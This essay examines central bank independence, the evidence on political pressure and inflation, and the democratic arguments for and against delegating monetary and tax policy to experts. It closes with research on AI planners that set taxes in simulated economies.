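Traders' bets on the Fed's next decisions show whether they expect political pressure to work. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) used three AI language models to search Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 for politicians' public demands on the Fed, and kept a classification only if at least two models agreed. Each demand for easier policy lowered the interest rate traders expected over the next three months by about 0.01 percentage points, equivalent to a four-percentage-point rise in the chance of a quarter-point cut at the next meeting. Demands for tighter policy had no detectable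 effect.

The effect was stronger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration. This suggests that traders probably did expect some demands to succeed, because the board's politics should not have mattered if politicians were merely demanding cuts when the economy was weakening. But traders did not expect the effect to last, and their inflation expectations did not change. They seem to have thought that ordinary pressure would have only a small influence on the Fed, which would still meet its inflation target.

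The attacks on the Fed since early 2025 may be different. Nagel describes a study in which the Bundesbank economists Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau examined President Trump's posts and selected press reports about the Fed. US government borrowing rates fell after these attacks, as they would if investors expected looser policy. But share prices also fell, the price of gold rose sharply and the dollar weakened. In Trump's first term, similar posts had raised share prices. Frankovic and Karau think investors were now worried about American institutions in general.

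On this evidence, attacks on independence partly succeed, though Nagel concludes that they "backfire". Government borrowing became cheaper, which is one thing the president wanted, and inflation expectations did not rise. Investors may have stayed calm because they trusted the Fed and the courts to resist, so their reaction does not show that losing independence would be harmless.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

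Independent central banks did not prevent the largest rise in prices that rich countries had seen in four decades. Shortages after the pandemic and higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine explain much of this, and changing interest rates could not have increased the supply of gas. But the Fed and the European Central Bank also responded late, raising rates only when inflation was already far above 2 percent.

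The delay happened largely because the experts' forecasts were wrong. In December 2021 the typical Fed official expected inflation to fall to 2.6 percent by the end of 2022, but it was almost 6 percent on the same measure. No president had ordered the Fed to wait, and a government with the same forecasts would probably have waited too. Independence lets officials act on their own judgement, which is a disadvantage when that judgement is wrong and nobody else can overrule it.

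Commitment seems to have held up better. Financial markets continued to imply American inflation of 2 to 3 percent five to ten years ahead. If people had stopped believing in the 2 percent target, they would have built high inflation into wages and long-term loans, as they did in the 1970s. Consumer price inflation fell from 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3 percent a year later, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. When Volcker brought inflation down in the early 1980s, unemployment rose above 10 percent. Cheaper energy and the end of the shortages also helped in 2023, so credibility doesn't explain the whole fall.

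Comparing countries gives mixed support for the claim that independence lowers inflation. Inflation was high in Turkey after its central bank governors were dismissed, which supports the claim. But inflation in Japan barely exceeded 4 percent, even though Garriga does not count its central bank as legally independent. Japan's decades of almost no inflation and its government's fuel and electricity subsidies may help explain this.

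Cochrane (2025) argues in *Central Bank Independence* that independence alone cannot produce commitment, and that the Fed needs a narrower mandate and tighter limits on its tools. The Fed's decision in 2020 to tolerate inflation above 2 percent for a time gives his argument some support, because the Fed loosened its own commitment despite being protected from politicians.

A similar test is now under way. Inflation has risen worldwide since the war in Iran raised oil prices, and Reuters' *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain, policymakers say* (2026) reports that political interference is growing as central banks raise rates or put off cuts.

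### What carries over to other kinds of delegation

The evidence supports delegation where elected governments face a persistent temptation in a known direction. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, a summary of her research, Binder reports that more than 90 percent of the pressure she found was for easier money. A delegate can do some good just by resisting that pressure, which takes no special skill. The studies of turnover and reform also show that a law protects the delegate only where governments usually obey the law, and this limit likely applies to any delegated task.

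Monetary policy is unusual in other ways. Low inflation appears to reduce long-run growth little or not at all, so a society gives up little by having officials who insist on it. Most public decisions involve a lasting trade-off between things people want, and no correlation can show that the delegate chose correctly. Inflation is also a single figure that a statistical office publishes every month, and bond prices give a daily estimate of whether people trust the central bank to control it. Researchers needed such measures to run even their imperfect tests of independence.

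The differences in inflation in these studies are mainly evidence about the effects of protection from politicians rather than expertise, because trained economists staff central banks whether or not politicians control them. An AI system that forecast inflation better than the Fed did in 2021 would have been very valuable, but the Fed could have used the system's forecasts without giving it control of interest rates or protecting it from being switched off.

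## Arguments over whether delegation to experts is democratic

In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson told Congress that American life had no place for a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". He thought elected governments should be able to reverse what unelected experts decide. In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, the political theorist Jens van ’t Klooster calls this Samuelson's principle. The principle counts against an independent central bank even if the bank keeps inflation low, so evidence about inflation cannot settle the matter.

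### Why expertise is not enough

Some of the strongest supporters of central bank independence reject the familiar argument that interest rates are too technical for politicians. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, points out that taxation is technical too, yet elected politicians write very detailed tax laws with help from consultants and civil servants. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a government that lacks expertise can ask an independent body for public advice and still make the decision itself.

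Van 't Klooster thinks this is harder than it sounds, because when evidence is inconclusive, experts struggle to report it without their own values affecting what they say. But the same values affect their decisions when they have the final word, and then nobody can overrule them.

### Voters who bind themselves

Majone and Tucker defend delegation as a way for governments to commit to long-term policies. Majone describes democracy as government for a limited time. Elections restrain the winners, but they also give politicians little reason to adopt policies that will succeed only after the next election, and no majority can bind the one that follows it. He finds the same problem in public utilities. Once a company has built a waterworks, politicians can please voters by forcing its prices below cost, and companies that foresee this will not build. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American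 states set up commissions to regulate utilities, taking over from cities. Some economic historians think the purpose was to reassure investors.

One argument holds that voters use an independent central bank to bind themselves, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Elster (1994), in *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, accepted that a bank created in this way comes from the people as much as parliament does, so critics can object to its effects but not to its origin. But he also called the story partly a myth, because Ulysses bound only himself, while those who write constitutions may bind others. For example, he describes the American Constitution's ban on states issuing paper money as the work of a minority elite protecting itself from the majority. Even founders who sincerely bind themselves also bind later generations, who never agreed to it.

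That last objection is weaker in the United States than in the euro area, because each new Congress could repeal the Fed's independence and, by not doing so, accepts it in some sense. But a commitment that is easy to undo is also less credible, so no design can fully secure both credibility and the consent of later legislatures.

Tucker has another argument, which does not depend on politicians being short-sighted. Surprise inflation works like a tax on people who hold money or government debt. A president or prime minister who controlled the currency could collect this tax without asking the legislature, which is supposed to control taxation. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, asks why unelected officials should hold such a power if elected ones should not. The answer she reports is that a government can spend the proceeds on winning votes, while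 central bankers care more about their professional reputations.

### Choosing only the means, and judging by results

Defenders also say that the legislature chooses the ends of policy and the experts choose only the means, but real mandates are too vague for this to be quite true. Van ’t Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, traces the steps between a law and its effects. Officials turn the legal goal into a measurable target, choose a strategy, set the interest rate and decide which assets to buy or accept as security for loans. Legislators seldom take part in any of this.

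A government that sets its central bank's inflation target still leaves the bank important choices. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed the target set by the Chancellor. The Bank chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that doing so would put 250,000 people out of work. It was therefore the Bank that decided how much extra inflation to accept to protect those jobs.

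Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy if its decisions reflect what citizens want, and output legitimacy if it solves their common problems well. Central banks can claim mainly output legitimacy. Majone defends independent regulators on similar grounds, and would address concerns about democracy by making them more accountable rather than less independent.

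Good results alone do not make an institution democratic, since a competent dictator could also keep prices stable. Citizens need some say in what counts as a good result. Tucker agrees, writing in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that if independent agencies are a way of committing to the people's purposes, "the people had better be let in".

### Tucker's conditions

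Tucker thinks a commitment problem alone does not justify delegation, because most of government has one. He sets out seven conditions, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, and argues that a legislature should shield an agency from everyday politics only if all seven hold and only after wide public debate.

| Condition | What it screens out |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Agencies with instructions as vague as "the public interest" |
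| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Questions that parties still dispute, and problems too small to justify giving up control |
| The government has trouble committing to a settled policy | Tasks for which it needs only good advice |
| The agency's instruments should work, and outside experts can judge them | Experiments, and fields in which the agency employs all the experts |
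| The agency will not make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power | Taxes and social security |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and judge whether the arrangement works | Work so secret that legislators learn of failure only afterwards |
| Society can give officials esteem for keeping to the goal | Posts whose holders would lose little by abandoning it |

Tucker's examples show how strict his conditions are. He thinks bank supervision has often failed the test of oversight, because supervisors would not publish their view of a bank's health and in effect asked the public to trust them. He also sees too much delegation in the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the law originally shielded from both Congress and the president. The condition about esteem assumes that officials care what others think of them, which is one reason the conditions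 may not transfer easily to an AI policymaker.

Tucker also has rules for designing an acceptable agency. If it has several goals, the legislature should rank them. A clear goal also gives politicians less reason to appoint allies, because the allies have less room to pursue anything else. In an emergency, officials should consult elected representatives before using their legal powers in ways nobody had imagined. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done this during its crisis.

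Morris argues that central banks fail Tucker's condition on distribution because they raise unemployment to bring down inflation. But Tucker's wording forbids only big distributional choices, so the disagreement is partly about how big the choices are. A central bank may meet the condition when it responds to an ordinary boom, but it comes close to failing when it decides how deep a recession to accept after an oil shock.

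### Delegating political choices openly

Van ’t Klooster thinks this approach starts from the wrong question, and he asks instead when a democracy may let unelected officials make major political choices. In his view, central banks already make such choices, so they break any rule that forbids them, and treating their work as technical only hides the choices.

He also thinks Samuelson's principle is too demanding. There are too few elected officials to make every political decision, and a strict version of the principle would forbid independent competition authorities or leaving the conduct of a war to the military. His main objection is that the principle would stop an elected government from delegating monetary policy even if voters wanted it to. The decision to delegate is itself political, and he wants elected governments to make it.

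Van ’t Klooster argues that a government that delegates must still justify its decision. The government should consider which policies it would give up by losing control of the bank, and whether it would have wanted to use them. He calls this a loss of economic sovereignty. The government then has to show that better monetary policy makes up for the loss, and "better" can include clearer public reasons as well as lower inflation.

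Before 2008 the loss seemed small, because central banks mostly used one blunt instrument to pursue a goal that few people disputed. Since then, the European Central Bank has bought the bonds of particular governments and of companies including oil firms, carmakers and the airline Ryanair. Elected governments could have used such purchases for their own economic or climate policies, and central bankers have no special skill in choosing among industries. Van ’t Klooster concludes that the old justification no longer applies to what central banks do. He suggests that governments extend and clarify the banks' goals, play a larger part in choosing instruments, or widen the expertise of the banks' leadership.

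Van ’t Klooster's approach is hard to reconcile with using central bank independence as a commitment to stable prices. If delegation must serve the government's aims, a new government with different aims could end it just when independence matters most. He can reply that stable prices are among the government's aims, but a government that wants a boom before an election will give them little weight.

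Governments may also delegate to avoid blame. When asked about higher interest rates in 2003, the Australian prime minister John Howard replied, "I'm not here to explain the Reserve Bank's decision". Morris quotes the economist Eric Leeper, who calls independence "a gift from elected officials to themselves". Van ’t Klooster's demand for a public justification would rule out this motive only if governments admitted to it.

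Central banks may follow elections more closely than their legal independence suggests. Within days of Joe Biden's election in 2020, the Fed announced that it would join an international network of central banks on climate policy, and it left days before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Adapting to elections may reduce conflict with voters, but it is not a dependable form of democratic control, and a bank that changes with each new president is less able to commit to a policy.

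### Did independence spread because it worked?

McNamara (2002) doubts that governments made their central banks independent because of the economic results. She argues that the evidence for better outcomes was weak and that the inflation problem was less severe than supporters of independence claimed. In her view, governments copied a respected model because it made them look responsible in uncertain times.

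Turkey fits this account well, since it copied western European law in 2001 and later ignored much of it. The countries that changed their laws to join the euro or obtain a loan fit it too. But a government can adopt an institution for appearances and still benefit from it. Later studies of political pressure also give better evidence that independence matters than McNamara had in 2002. Respectability may be part of how independence works, because people who respect a central bank are more likely to expect low inflation.

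In 2017 Larry Summers made a related objection in an exchange with Tucker. Inflation was then too low, so he thought the argument about time inconsistency had lost its force. He also thought monetary policy had moved closer to ordinary politics, because it now depended more on exchange rates, cooperation with the government's budget policy and the allocation of credit. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to stimulate the economy after 2008, because low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and because investors would have suspected politicians of planning to inflate away the government's debts. The return of high inflation in 2021 has since weakened Summers's point about time inconsistency, but not his point that monetary policy has become more political.

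### Does independence favour finance?

Adam Posen, who had argued that the financial industry's influence explained low inflation, later said that independence "sounds like, in some ways, a right wing coup". He added that in many ways it was one, although economists presented it as making everyone better off. *Financial Citizenship*, which quotes him, also recounts Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that bankers sit on the boards of the regional Reserve Banks that help oversee them. Sanders compared this to letting the head of Exxon run the Environmental Protection Agency.

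Summers accepted much of this criticism. He called it indefensible that a Goldman Sachs director had chaired the New York Fed's board in 2008 as a representative of the public. But he opposed giving Congress more control, and saw a tension between acquiring expertise and avoiding capture by the industry that has it.

Morris compares independent central banks to bills of rights, which also put some decisions beyond the reach of majorities. She finds such limits easier to justify when they protect vulnerable minorities, and argues that central banks mostly protect the owners of capital, who already have plenty of influence. Tucker replies that people of all political views value stable prices, and points out that a Labour government made the Bank of England independent. In Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, he suggests that right-wing parties expect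 the left to mishandle monetary policy and lose office as a result, so Labour protected itself by giving up that power.

This explains why a left-wing party might want independence, but it does not show who gains from it. If Labour needed to reassure investors, the investors' influence is part of the explanation. Central bank policies after 2008 are mixed evidence about who gains, since low interest rates hurt savers while bond purchases raised the value of financial assets.

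### Shared blind spots

Experts may also make the same mistakes. Elster feared that central bankers could keep following a rigid school of thought while unemployment rose. Van ’t Klooster cites Christopher Adolph's data on 20 central banks in developed countries from 1950 to 2000. Of their board members, 95 percent were men, and 47 percent had never worked outside finance or the bureaucracy. Members from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. This suggests that the choice of experts partly determines the policy, though it doesn't show whose preference was better for the public.

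Defenders of independence can answer that a committee whose members vote separately will expose disagreement, and that Tucker's conditions require outside experts who can criticise the bank. Neither safeguard helps much if those experts have the same training as the committee. But political control would not obviously solve this problem, since a finance minister would probably have relied on the same mistaken forecasts in 2021.

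Elster's remedy was to add "checks on the checks", and Australia has such a check. If its treasurer and central bank cannot agree on monetary policy, the government can impose its own, but it must accept responsibility for the policy and put both sides' explanations before Parliament. No government has ever used this power. In 2023 the Labor government proposed abolishing it but did not win enough support in Parliament.

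Morris thinks the threat of an override encourages useful discussion. As treasurers, John Howard used it in 1982 to get banks to lend more for house purchases, and Paul Keating used it in the late 1980s to press for higher interest rates. Keating's case shows that politicians do not always want easier money, but Howard's is closer to the kind of interference that independence should prevent. Such threats are often private, so voters may not learn of them.

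### Where defenders and critics largely agree

Tucker would leave individual decisions to the agency, while Morris wants the government to keep the last word. Van ’t Klooster lets experts make more political choices than Tucker does, if elected governments authorise them. Despite these differences, they and most of the other writers here could accept the following conditions:

- Elected representatives decide whether to delegate, after a public debate, and can later change or end the arrangement.
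- They give a public reason to expect better decisions from the delegate than from themselves.
- They set goals that outsiders can check, and explain what the delegate should do when goals conflict.
- They keep the largest choices about who gains and who loses, or give explicit instructions for making them.
- The delegate explains its decisions in public and answers questions about them.
- The law settles in advance who decides when an emergency takes the delegate beyond its usual task.

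## Why taxes and redistribution stayed with elected bodies

Elected politicians still set tax rates almost everywhere, even though governments are tempted to break promises about taxes for much the same reason as promises about inflation. If that temptation alone justified handing a task to independent officials, democracies would have delegated tax policy as well.

### Taxing what investors have already built

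Suppose a company can build a factory for £100 million that will produce goods worth £120 million next year and then wear out. If it invested the money abroad instead, it would have £105 million next year. The government promises to tax the factory only £10 million, so the company expects to keep £110 million and builds it. But a finished factory cannot move abroad, so the government could then take £60 million, and the company would still run the factory to keep the rest. A company that foresees this will invest abroad, and the government will collect nothing.

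A government that cared only about its citizens would face the same temptation. Income taxes discourage work, so raising £1 this way might cost people £1.20. A surprise tax on an existing factory discourages nothing, because the company has already built it. The government could take the extra £50 million from the factory, cut income tax by the same amount and save its citizens £10 million.

*A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1980) recommended a rule for taxes, not an independent tax authority. Tax rates would stay nearly constant through booms and recessions, and the budget would balance on average. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes other protections. A government can build a reputation for fair treatment or sign treaties that protect foreign investors. Most American states limit their own borrowing, which makes them less likely to become desperate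 for money.

These protections are incomplete. After energy prices jumped in 2022, Britain put an extra 25 percent tax on the profits of North Sea oil and gas producers, and later raised it to 38 percent. Supporters could fairly say that the profits came from a war rather than the producers' investments, but companies deciding whether to drill now have to allow for similar taxes. Reputation and rules can also restrain inflation, so they do not explain why governments delegated interest rates but kept control of taxes.

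### Blinder's independent tax authority

Blinder's *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), written soon after he left the Fed, asks why tax policy is treated differently from monetary policy. He had often defended the Fed's independence by saying that monetary policy is technical, takes years to work and causes pain before it brings benefits. He realised that all of this was equally true of tax policy. This made him first doubt the case for independent central banks, and then wonder whether Congress should delegate more.

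Blinder sketched a federal tax authority "without necessarily advocating such a change". The president would appoint its members for fixed terms and could remove them only for cause. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage activities such as saving or home ownership, and how to share the burden between rich and poor. The authority would work out the details and publish its reasoning and supporting material. Congress could let the authority decide some matters alone, or vote on its whole package without amendments. Blinder thought this might make politicians more accountable, because they would have to state goals that are now hidden in the tax code.

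Blinder gave the example of a lower tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets such as shares. Experts can estimate whether the cut would increase investment. If it would increase investment but also favour the wealthy, he thought legislators should decide whether to make it.

Blinder saw one important difference between monetary and tax policy. Interest rates affect nearly everyone, whereas the details of a tax code help or harm particular groups. Lobbying is worst in such cases, which is a reason to use independent experts. But these cases also depend most on judgements about who deserves to win or lose, which is a reason to use elected politicians. Blinder called this "a genuine dilemma" and did not resolve it.

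Goals are harder to separate from details in tax policy than in monetary policy. A government can state an inflation target as a single figure. To give a tax authority equally clear instructions, Congress would have to decide how much more a family on $200,000 should pay than one on $50,000, and how far children, illness or a mortgage should change those amounts. If Congress left these questions open, the authority would be deciding who pays. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* in 2026, a president could probably also remove the authority's members at will if they made binding rules.

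Blinder's comparison can also be used to argue against central bank independence. The political scientists Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara replied to him in 1999, in an essay reposted as *Bank on Democracy* (2020). They pointed out that short-term thinking and special interests affect countless policies, and argued that monetary policy is "simply not that distinctive". Anyone who would not let experts run social security or foreign policy therefore needs a further reason to let them set interest rates.

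### What officials and politicians work for

The economists Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), looked for the reason in what motivates each kind of policymaker. In their model, results depend on ability and effort, but outsiders see only the results. A bureaucrat wants to appear able, perhaps to get a better job or to be remembered well, and outsiders judge the bureaucrat against a goal set in advance. A politician wants to win the next election and needs to satisfy only enough voters to do so.

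Bureaucrats try harder at technical tasks because ability varies widely in them and good results are impressive, but politicians don't try harder at these tasks because a little extra effort is less likely to decide an election when ability varies widely. This helps explain why elected bodies delegated decisions about interest rates, but not why they kept control of taxes, which are also technical.

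*Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a 2005 draft by Alesina and Tabellini, contains a fuller version of the model that allows for goals that change. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that voters will want a policy to achieve one aim and a 30 percent chance that they will want another. A bureaucrat told to pursue the likelier aim puts in 10 units of effort, of which voters can expect 7 to be useful. A politician who puts in only 8 units, but directs them all at whatever voters turn out to want, is the better choice. If the likelier aim had a 90 percent chance, the bureaucrat would be better, because voters could expect 9 useful units. People's wish for low inflation is fairly stable, while opinions about how much tax the rich should pay can change with a war, a recession or an election.

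Politicians also do better when a policy creates losers who should be compensated. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a highway that benefits most people but harms the owners of nearby property. An official whom outsiders judge by the total benefit gains nothing by compensating the owners, because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. A politician who needs the owners' votes will pay them or offer them something else they want. But the politician in the model puts less effort into the policies themselves, because failure at any one of them can lose the election.

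In the model, politicians are the better choice for only some kinds of redistribution. Suppose a policymaker has £90 to divide among three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives two of them £45 each and the third nothing. A bureaucrat told to divide the money equally gives each person £30, which cautious voters would prefer if they did not know whether they would be in the majority. But a bureaucrat without clear instructions might divide the money arbitrarily, and then the politician is safer. The hard part is writing down what counts as fair, and anyone who asked an AI system to design a tax schedule would face the same problem.

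India's Finance Commission, an independent body, has had some success distributing central tax revenue among the states by criteria such as poverty. Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's finding that its payments matched those criteria better than payments by a second commission made up of politicians. However, dividing existing revenue among a few dozen states is much simpler than deciding what each household should pay.

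Politicians may keep control of taxes out of self-interest. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, assume that politicians choose which tasks to delegate. In their model, politicians keep redistribution because it helps them build winning coalitions, and they keep policies that attract campaign contributions. They prefer to delegate risky tasks so that someone else can take the blame for failures.

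If this is right, current practice is poor evidence of what democracies should delegate. Alesina and Tabellini would leave welfare policy to politicians because its effects are broad. But they think independent officials could decide detailed tax provisions, which often matter a great deal to a few companies and little to anyone else. A company can legally donate to a politician's campaign but would have to bribe an official. Their theory therefore supports much of Blinder's proposal.

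### Taxation and representation

Legislatures gained much of their power by controlling taxes. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from raising money without Parliament's consent. In the 1760s, American colonists objected to British taxes because they elected nobody to the Parliament that imposed them. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that bills to raise revenue must start in the House of Representatives. When the Constitution took effect, the House was the only part of the federal government that voters elected directly.

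Representation may even have helped governments keep their promises. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English Crown became a more reliable borrower after 1688 because it could no longer raise or spend money without Parliament, where many members wanted it to repay its debts. David Stasavage later found that this arrangement worked well only while the party closest to the lenders was in power. An elected body can protect lenders if enough of its members share the lenders' interests, but a change of majority can end that protection.

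The United States has opposite traditions for money and taxes. Chief Justice Roberts relied on a tradition of keeping presidents away from the currency when he defended the Fed's independence in *Trump v. Cook*. The tradition for taxes is that people should pay only what their representatives have approved. That tradition is little evidence of who would design the best taxes, but taxpayers may resist even a sensible tax if they think nobody had the right to impose it.

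### What governments have handed over

Governments have delegated some work on taxes and spending, usually with tight limits.

| Arrangement | What elected politicians handed over | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Budget Responsibility (Britain, since 2010) | Official budget forecasts, and the judgement of whether the government is likely to meet its own budget rules | All decisions on taxes, spending and the rules |
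| Base closure commissions (United States, five rounds from 1988 to 2005) | The choice of which military bases to close | The decision to hold a round, and the power to reject a whole list |
| Independent Payment Advisory Board (United States, 2010 to 2018) | Automatic cuts to Medicare payments if spending grew too fast | Benefits and premiums, and the power to substitute other savings |
| Presidential tariffs (United States) | Power to tax imports for purposes and on conditions set by Congress | All other taxes |

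The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a fiscal council, an independent body that assesses a government's budget plans. Governments often prefer optimistic forecasts, which make tax cuts look affordable. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts in 33 countries had been too optimistic on average. The OBR can estimate how much a tax cut will add to borrowing, but the law forbids it to examine alternative policies, so it cannot recommend a different tax.

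A forecaster can still influence politicians. In September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts after turning down an offer of a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The announcement helped set off a bond market crisis that forced the Bank of England to step in, and the government soon abandoned most of the cuts. The missing forecast was only one cause of the crisis, but two years later Parliament passed a law ensuring that the OBR could assess any very large change in taxes or spending. In the United States, Blinder (2024) thought economists had little influence on policy but described the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, as influential.

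The base closure commissions had real power. Closing a base saves the country money but eliminates many jobs in one district, so its representatives fight hard to keep it open. Congress closed no major base for about a decade before 1988. It then let commissions review the Pentagon's lists of bases to close. Blinder describes Congress as having a single up-or-down vote on each list. The default also mattered, because the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against all of them, which it never did. Blinder concluded that politicians may be eager to give up power when the job is to share out pain.

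The 2010 US health reform provided for a board of 15 experts to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Whenever spending per patient was on course to grow too fast, the board was to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere. The law barred the board from rationing care, cutting benefits or raising premiums, so its savings would have come mainly from payments to doctors, hospitals and drug companies. Critics in both parties still objected to unelected officials making such decisions. Spending grew too slowly to trigger any cuts, no president nominated a member, and Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

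The base-closure commissions and the Medicare board were both supposed to impose losses that Congress found difficult to impose itself. But after the Cold War most politicians agreed that the country had too many bases, and each commission finished its work and dissolved. The Medicare board would have been permanent, and the parties disagreed about how much to spend on Medicare. Even the base-closure commissions fell out of use, as Congress refused repeated Pentagon requests for another round after 2005.

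Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, are the largest exception to legislative control of taxation. Congress used to set thousands of rates itself, and lobbyists fought over them. Since 1934 it has let presidents change many rates within limits. This resembles Blinder's division of labour, except that Congress delegated to an elected politician rather than a panel of experts.

In 2025 President Trump went beyond those limits by using a 1977 emergency powers law that does not mention tariffs. He raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent in less than a week, and to 125 percent the next day. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law gave him no power to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the law. The majority found that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it does so clearly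 and with careful limits, and that no other law uses "regulate" to mean "tax".

Three of the six justices also thought a court should require especially clear language before finding that Congress has given away such an important power, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Because the ruling was about what the law meant, Congress can still delegate tariff powers if it does so plainly. By early August the government had refunded about $100 billion of the $166 billion it had collected, according to *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026).

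Trump replaced the cancelled tariffs with a 10 percent tariff under a 1974 trade law. This power lapses after 150 days unless Congress extends it (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). Another part of the same law has no such deadline but requires the government to find that a country has traded unfairly. Congress has therefore delegated some power to tax, but limited it with either a deadline or a required finding of unfair trade.

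### Central banks redistribute too

Central banks are an awkward case for the principle that independent officials should not decide who gains and who pays. In 2012 the Bank of England estimated that its bond purchases had raised the value of British households' shares and bonds by about £600 billion. The richest 5 percent of households owned about 40 percent of these assets. The Bank's economists later estimated that, by 2014, bond purchases and interest rate cuts together had added about £350,000 to the wealth of an average household in the richest tenth and about £3,000 to that of an average household in the poorest tenth.

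The gains in Britain were extremely uneven in cash terms, but the same study found that standard measures of inequality had barely changed, because wealth rose by roughly similar percentages across most of the population. Michele Lenza and Jiri Slacalek estimated that the European Central Bank's purchases raised incomes most among the poorest fifth of households, mainly by reducing unemployment. But a study of Danish tax records from 1987 to 2014 found that interest rate cuts raised the incomes of richer people by a larger percentage. Economists agree that loose money affects rich and poor differently, but they disagree about whether it increases inequality overall.

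The philosopher Peter Dietsch argues, with Clément Fontan and François Claveau, that central banks give too little weight to how their policies affect inequality. Traditionally, central banks handled efficiency and governments handled fairness, but each instrument central banks have used since 2008 benefits different people. Dietsch and his co-authors do not think a central bank can excuse an increase in inequality just by calling it an unintended side effect.

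Central bankers reply that redistributing wealth as a side effect is different from aiming to do it. Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed during its bond purchases, wrote in 2015 that policies meant to change the distribution of income and wealth belong to elected officials. The Fed bought bonds to revive the economy, and shareholders gained as a result. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegation likewise rule out only big distributive choices.

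The strongest argument for this reply is that outsiders can check an agency's results against its aim. A legislature can compare inflation with its target regardless of who gained, but it cannot judge how well an agency shares out the tax burden without deciding what a fair share is. A central bank that also tried to reduce inequality would have to decide how much extra inflation a given reduction was worth, and no mandate specifies this.

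The reply works better for interest rates than for some bond purchases. Suppose a central bank could raise inflation by the same amount with either of two programmes, and knew that one would benefit shareholders more. Both would serve its inflation target equally well, so choosing between them would be a choice about distribution, even if the bank did not intend it as one. Elected politicians could settle such choices in advance, or offset the effects afterwards through taxes. But offsetting them requires estimates of who gained, and the Bank of England published its first such estimates more than three years after it began buying bonds, at the request of a parliamentary committee.

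## AI systems that propose or set economic rules

An AI system can analyse data for officials, propose a rule that officials can reject, or make a decision that takes effect without anyone's approval. Central banks already use AI for analysis. Researchers have trained systems to set taxes and interest rates and to divide shared money, but so far the systems' decisions have taken effect only in simulations and small experiments.

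### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained an AI system to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The system sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

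The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and gradually shift towards those that score well. A worker's score rises with income after tax and falls with effort. The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. If equality rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 while output falls from 1,000 coins to 800, the score rises from 500 to 560. The researchers chose this formula, so they also chose how much output the planner should give up for equality.

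A planner can't easily learn which taxes work while workers are still learning how to respond. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by letting the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner began to learn.

They compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the tax rate on an extra pound of income:

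tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + ae)

G is the value society places on extra income for people who earn above that level. The number a is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and e measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0 and a is 1.5, the rate is 73 percent when e is 0.25 and 57 percent when e is 0.5.

In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored 16 percent higher than those from Saez's formula, even though some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax. *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that the planner arrived at the same taxes as the formula in a much simpler economy that fits the formula's assumptions. This result is a useful check on the method because economists already know the right answer for that economy.

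Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people recruited online, who played a version of the game and were paid according to their results. With these players, the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's, though they did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The 16 percent advantage therefore depended on simulated workers. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applied the method to pandemic restrictions but did not endorse using its results for real policy.

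### Taxpayers played by language models

More recent simulations use language models, which can play workers with opinions as well as incomes. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers with skills based on US census data. Each worker had a short written biography, such as one describing an entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes were "a punishment for success". Another language model acted as the planner, which read the results of earlier taxes and adjusted the rates in seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points at a time.

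The planner did much better when people had more time to adapt. It reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare when a tax year lasted 8 simulation steps, and 90 percent when it lasted 128. Central banks face the same difficulty because they often have to choose the next interest rate before they know the effect of the last one.

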